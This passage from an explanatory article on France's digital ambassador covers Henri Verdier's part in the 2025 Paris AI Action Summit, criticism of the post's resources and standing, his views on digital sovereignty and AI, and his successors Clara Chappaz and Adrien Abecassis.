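Two new organisations came out of the summit. One of them, Current AI, is the public-interest platform mentioned in the statement, and it pays for high-quality datasets, open-source tools and ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects. Before the summit, there was talk of a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years. Wikipedia's *AI Action Summit* gives the launch funding as $400 million, less than a sixth of that, and lists ten governments as backers, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic foundations also supported it. It is unclear how much of the larger sum has followed or what that money has paid for. Public-interest AI belonged to Tisné's track, although it matches Verdier's long-standing interest in digital commons, meaning software, data and standards that anyone may use and no single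 company controls.

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, makes free software that platforms can use to find and remove harmful content, especially child sexual abuse material. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* lists its launch among the summit's four significant outcomes. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, so it was much more an industry project than a French state one. ROOST helped test two open models that OpenAI released in October 2025, which sort content according to a policy the user writes.

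Mike Bracken, a member of Macron's Global Tech Thinkers group, thought these organisations were the most far-reaching result of the summit. In Public Digital's *Reframing the AI debate* (2025), he cared less about Britain's missing signature than about whether Britain would take part in Current AI and share data. He was hardly neutral, but he had a point, because an organisation with a budget can act without waiting for sixty governments to agree.

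### The dispute over safety

Max Tegmark, the physicist behind a 2023 letter calling for a pause in the development of powerful AI, told The Guardian, in *‘Engine of inequality’*, that he felt he had been living in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and the media ignore an approaching comet. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the defence think tank RUSI, the organisers left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Stanford political scientist Rob Reich saw a major shift in AI governance from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest.

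The text of the statement largely supports them. One of its six priorities includes safety, and a later paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. But in that paragraph the signatories promise to keep addressing only risks to the integrity of information. The paragraph does not mention catastrophic harm, although the Bletchley declaration, which both the United States and China signed, had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The companies had accepted a task and a deadline in Seoul, but the Paris summit did not set them new ones.

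RUSI's complaint about the programme needs some qualification, because safety was on it. On 10 February, a one-hour panel with a Japanese vice-minister and a research executive from the AI company Cohere discussed progress on the Seoul commitments, according to interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that came out of Bletchley, during the science days before the summit. But a panel is much weaker than asking each company in front of governments whether it had kept its promise.

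The summit's defenders thought the earlier meetings had been too narrow. An article from eTrade for all called Paris a success because it ended Bletchley's focus on long-term risk and turned to innovation and the public good. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had many criticisms of the summit but saw one real gain in the sustainability of AI becoming a subject of international politics. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the summit that most developing countries were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead.

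The claim that Paris had wider participation is correct. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, while people from over 100 countries came to Paris. It is also true that energy, market concentration and public uses of AI received far more attention than before. The claim that the earlier summits neglected present harms is only partly true. The Bletchley declaration mentions bias, privacy and human rights, and countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil signed it. But Bletchley and Seoul did little about these subjects compared with what they did about advanced models.

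France could have broadened the agenda without dropping catastrophic risk from the statement. Verdier had said in Riyadh that the new subjects would be discussed in addition to catastrophic risk, but in the statement they mostly replaced it. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, still did not sign.

Verdier was only partly responsible for the summit's outcome. Macron chose its purpose, Bouverot led the preparations and the search for a consensus text, and the companies' safety commitments fell under Poupard's track, which was supposed to take stock of them. Verdier shared the view behind the change of emphasis and defended it in public, but he did not have the authority to impose it. He and Singh were responsible for the governance work, and the British complaint about a lack of clarity applies to him directly there, since France had set out to clarify global governance.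 He brought 29 governments together for seven months, but neither he nor Bouverot could make the US government want common rules.

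## The debate over the post and Verdier's successors, 2025–2026

Two assessments of the post came out in 2025, as France prepared to replace Verdier after almost seven years. In May, the Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, reported on all the thematic ambassadors. One of its proposals, which Renaissance Numérique quoted with approval two months later, was that all these ambassadors meet once a year to discuss staff, budgets and accountability, and that smaller groups meet informally two or three times a year. The Court suggested grouping the digital ambassador with colleagues responsible for terrorism and criminal threats, for science, or for the Mediterranean and the Indo-Pacific. The proposal implies that such meetings were not yet routine.

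Parliament had taken a more favourable view five years earlier. The Sénat's *Le contrôle budgétaire relatif aux ambassadeurs thématiques*, a summary of Delahaye and Féraud's work, found that the twenty thematic ambassadors in office in January 2020 met the needs of French diplomacy, "no doubt better than before". Renaissance Numérique examined only the digital post and was much more critical.

### A small office with a wide brief

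In June 2025 the ambassador's office had seven full-time-equivalent staff, according to Renaissance Numérique. They were the ambassador, a deputy, three policy officers, an assistant, an apprentice and an intern. Verdier had led a team of five in 2020, so the office had barely grown, although it had since worked on an AI summit and a UN digital agreement. Denmark, with less than a tenth of France's population, had twelve people in Copenhagen alone and technical advisers in several embassies. The United States had a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy.

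These comparisons are rough, because few governments publish what they spend on such teams. The French figure also leaves out the ministry's other digital officials, but the ambassador had no authority over them. The think tank's main complaint was the ambassador's weak position. It called the post "very marginal" within the ministry, in both influence and money, and thought that other departments often only half listened to the ambassador. On cybersecurity and disinformation, some of them bypassed him.

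Departments had learned to work with Verdier before he spoke in public, but they could still keep their most important negotiations to themselves. Much of Verdier's influence also came from his own expertise and contacts, which his successor would not inherit.

Renaissance Numérique welcomed the president's interest in digital issues and the large conferences it had produced since 2017, but thought that both diluted the ambassador's influence. It cited Verdier's limited role in the Paris AI summit as an example.

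It made three recommendations:

1. Secure the post and its role. The ambassador should stay at the foreign ministry, keep a broad brief that runs from internet governance to AI, and keep the title "ambassadeur pour le numérique".
2. Anchor the post more firmly in the government. The ambassador should attend all the relevant meetings between ministries, be able to raise an alarm without going through the foreign ministry, and have a privileged channel to the Élysée and a formal link with the national council for AI and digital affairs.
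3. Provide enough people and money. The think tank wanted a dedicated team, a fund for digital diplomacy, and an official to follow EU negotiations on digital laws from Paris and Brussels.

The think tank admitted that the third was the hardest to get at a time of budget cuts. It suggested that French associations already present at international meetings, naming Afnic, which manages the ".fr" domain, and the Internet Society, could make up some of the shortfall by passing on information and supporting French positions. An Afnic adviser contributed to the note, so the suggestion was not entirely disinterested. Following the suggestion would also make the ambassador partly reliant on organisations with their own interests in how the internet is run.

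Renaissance Numérique had seen that the government was tempted to add "AI" to the ambassador's title, and warned that this could reduce a broad job to one technology. The government soon added it anyway. On 10 December 2025 a decree named Clara Chappaz ambassador "pour le numérique et l'intelligence artificielle", according to HATVP (2026), the authority that checks public officials' interests. The worry was reasonable, since AI attracts ministers and heads of state in a way that domain names do not, and an office of eight people cannot follow everything. But the title does not determine how those people spend their time, and AI had already been part of the job since 2019.

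### Verdier on dependence

Verdier told deputies twice, as ambassador in October 2020 and as a former ambassador in March 2026, that the purpose of France's digital diplomacy was to let the country make its own choices about technology. By the second hearing he was director general of the Inria Foundation, though he made clear that he was not speaking for Inria itself.

According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2020), Verdier told deputies that the developers of 90% of smartphone apps had accepted terms of service from Apple and Google's Android, and often from Facebook, PayPal or Google Maps too. Any of these companies could change its terms overnight. In 2018, when Verdier was head of the state's IT, Google raised its Maps prices a hundredfold for some users, and he saw local government offices close websites because they could not afford €3,000 a year.

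A country could respond by shutting itself behind a firewall or by trying to dominate everyone else. Verdier proposed strategic autonomy as a third way, and divided it into four parts:

- security, because a country that others can "unplug" is not sovereign;
- the power to create, in research and culture as well as business, since whoever invents a service largely determines what there will be to regulate;
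- the power to set rules, as the EU had done with its data protection regulation, which California, Mexico and India had followed to varying degrees;
- control over the resources that innovators build on, through European industry and through digital commons such as OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia.

He did not think French ownership guaranteed any of this, and said sovereignty could also include being able to change supplier. He conceded that France had perhaps too often used the word to protect struggling companies close to those in power.

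In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026), Verdier recalled how other Europeans received French talk of digital sovereignty when he became ambassador. Northern governments suspected a "Bonapartist" threat to free expression. Former Eastern bloc countries did not want to upset the United States, and the Atlantic trading nations wanted to protect their trade with it. French diplomats learned to say "strategic autonomy" or "self-determination" instead. At his last meeting with his European counterparts, one joked that Donald Trump had turned the British into Europeans and the Europeans into Gaullists.

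By 2026 Verdier had a much more serious example than map prices in the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom Trump had sanctioned for his work there. Overnight, Guillou lost access to Amazon, Uber and Netflix, and to some French services that relied on an American company such as PayPal for part of the payment. Verdier complained that the EU had not used its "blocking" regulation, which is meant for foreign sanctions of this kind.

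However, he wanted France to have enough bargaining power of its own, not to make everything itself. He told deputies that no country is fully independent, and cited the tariff dispute in which China responded to Trump by threatening to raise the price of rare earths. The dispute ended within three weeks. He thought France would need to do four things: support start-ups, build up national industries where that makes sense (as in defence), regulate, and promote open standards and digital commons.

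Each has a weakness, and Verdier acknowledged most of them. A national champion can itself become a monopoly, and "changing the nationality of the tyrant" would not make the market freer. Regulation works best at EU level. When Spain tried to make Google pay newspapers for their articles, Google closed its news service there, but it began to pay after a European directive was introduced. Yet the United States could retaliate in a different field. According to Verdier, Vance had threatened that the United States would leave NATO if the EU fined an American social network under its law on online platforms. Verdier doubted that this would happen, but he could not say whether European law would withstand such pressure.

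Digital commons cost little, but they need people and money to survive. Verdier thought Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had become wholly dependent on Google's funding. As ambassador he supported a European consortium for digital commons, which took three years of negotiation with Brussels and received only a few million euros. He also saw a diplomatic use for digital commons. In 2020 he said that a developing country choosing between a Chinese network and Facebook's could instead build an open-source base it controlled, and that the French development agency was beginning to fund such work. Emerging economies wary of depending on Europe might accept shared code more readily than a French product.

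### What he admired in India

Verdier's favourite model was what India calls digital public infrastructure, shared technical systems that public rules keep open to everyone. He had worked with India on it as ambassador. In payments, the Indian state requires every bank to offer the same free software interface, and more than six hundred private payment services compete on top of it. Google has most of the market, by his account, but it cannot shut the others out because it owns neither the data nor the infrastructure.

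He also gave the example of a rickshaw drivers' union in Bangalore, which commissioned its own booking app for about €5,000 because it did not want to hand Uber 40% of its members' income. The app cost so little because an open standard called Beckn already described journeys, identities and payments in a form any programmer could use.

The designers of these systems had told him they thought the state should step in where one company might capture a market, where a service benefits so many people that public money is the simplest way to pay for it, and where an intermediary serves both sides of a deal and may cheat either. They left everything else to private companies.

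The idea is attractive, and it answers the French worry about monopoly without creating a state monopoly, but it has limits. Google's share shows that open infrastructure keeps a market open but does not stop a large foreign company from leading it. The Indian systems are also inexpensive because, as Verdier pointed out, they consist of interfaces and rules and do not need vast data centres. The most capable AI models do need them, which makes the Indian approach hard to apply to those models.

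### The race for larger models

Verdier answered that Europe should not compete in that race. In March 2026 he told deputies that Europe was trapped in a contest of size, based on the belief that one or two gigantic AIs with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would inevitably win. He said that China, India and many European researchers did not believe this was the future of AI, and he called Europe's acceptance of that belief a form of ideological domination.

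He had a sound economic reason for looking elsewhere. In 2020 he had described the digital economy as winner-take-all, so anyone who starts second and imitates the leader has already lost. On that reasoning, Europe should choose a contest it could win. He suggested industrial AI, trained on factory data not yet made public. One goal might be to use digital technology to cut European factories' use of energy and raw materials by 30%.

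As of December 2026, events have mostly gone against him on general ability. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have enormous computing resources, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. These three companies do not publish the size of their leading models, so parameter count alone may matter less than he feared. So far, he has been right to doubt that only one or two systems would remain. But no small or inexpensive model has made the large ones unnecessary, and China is competing hard in the race he thought it had doubts about.

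Verdier's case for industrial AI is stronger, because a factory that wants to save energy does not necessarily need the most capable general model. But if Europe left general models to foreign companies, it would still depend on them for research, programming and much office work. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026) mentions the cut-off of Anthropic's Claude Fable in Europe that June. Verdier had described the danger of such disconnections well, but industrial AI would not have given those users a replacement.

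Macron responded more ambitiously in a speech that month for the tenth anniversary of VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. He called for alternatives to American and Chinese technology, support for open source and a preference for European products, as Lellouche reports. Verdier would agree about open source. He was more careful about European preference, because a company that could charge the state well above the market price might never find another customer. He did accept that public purchasing could help French cloud companies, which he thought were technically as good as their rivals but worse at selling.

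Macron's policy also relied on foreign money. At the March hearing, the deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin asked whether an AI campus planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris, would increase France's dependence. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was investing $35 billion in the campus alongside the American chipmaker Nvidia and the French company Mistral AI. According to the Assemblée nationale, Verdier called this a permanent dilemma, because France wanted independent companies but also needed investors. He added that a data centre at least could not leave the country overnight. His answer is fair but incomplete, since the chips inside would still come from abroad.

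His case for a smaller measure was more persuasive. When he arrived at the state's IT directorate, a large cloud contract was about to go out to tender, and he knew that no French company would bid. He asked for a clause requiring a test, before signature, that the state could move its data elsewhere within fifteen days. His colleagues refused. Such a clause costs very little and would make a threat to cut off service much less frightening, though it would not create a European rival to Amazon.

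### From minister to ambassador

Clara Chappaz brought a different background to the post. After attending ESSEC business school, she worked for e-commerce start-ups in Asia and took an MBA at Harvard in 2018, according to the OECD's *Clara Chappaz*. She founded Lullaby, an online marketplace for baby products, and joined the luxury clothing resale company Vestiaire Collective in 2019, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*. She ran the Mission French Tech, the state body that supports start-ups, from November 2021 to September 2024.

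She then entered the government as secretary of state for AI and digital affairs under the minister for higher education and research. In December 2024 she became minister delegate under the economy minister, with the same portfolio. She was France's AI minister during the Paris summit and left the government in October 2025, two months before her appointment as ambassador.

Chappaz's appointment was unusual because Martinon was a career official and Verdier a technologist, and neither had been a minister. She already knew the subject from inside the government, and foreign ministers and company heads were probably more willing to meet her than an unknown official. But she had spent most of her career helping companies grow. That experience suited the promotion of French business, one of the post's official aims since 2017, more obviously than the negotiations on international law in cyberspace.

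*Clara Chappaz*, a speaker biography from Paris Blockchain Week, describes her change of role. As a minister she had made rules and funding decisions in France. As ambassador she was to lead French positions in the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD, represent France at gatherings such as the AI summit in India, and coordinate with her foreign counterparts. The biography shows that the brief remained broad on paper after the change of title, but it describes only her duties, not how much she shaped any of these negotiations.

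Her time in the post included the Indian AI summit, much of France's G7 presidency and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but she stayed for only about eight months. The normal term is three years, and Verdier served seven. Little more than a year after Renaissance Numérique had asked for a post that would survive changes of personnel, the government had to find a new ambassador.

FW.MEDIA reports that she took over the work of two advisers at the Élysée, Victoire Vandeville and Claire Vernet-Garnier. Her brief includes digital sovereignty and protecting children from the risks of online platforms. The new ambassador now has a predecessor in the president's office who knows the job, which may give him something like the privileged channel that Renaissance Numérique wanted. It could also strengthen the tendency that the think tank complained of, for the Élysée to lead and the ambassador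 to follow.

### Adrien Abecassis

Adrien Abecassis, who replaced her in August 2026, came from the Paris Peace Forum. The Forum brings governments together with companies, researchers and associations, which is also much of the ambassador's work. This experience is probably more useful in a small office with few formal powers than experience running a ministry.

He also took over late in Macron's presidency, with an election due in the spring of 2027. A three-year term would last until August 2029, but the next president could end it early. Chappaz's position at the Élysée is even less secure, since a new president chooses new advisers, so the ambassador could lose any informal channel to him within a year of taking up the post.
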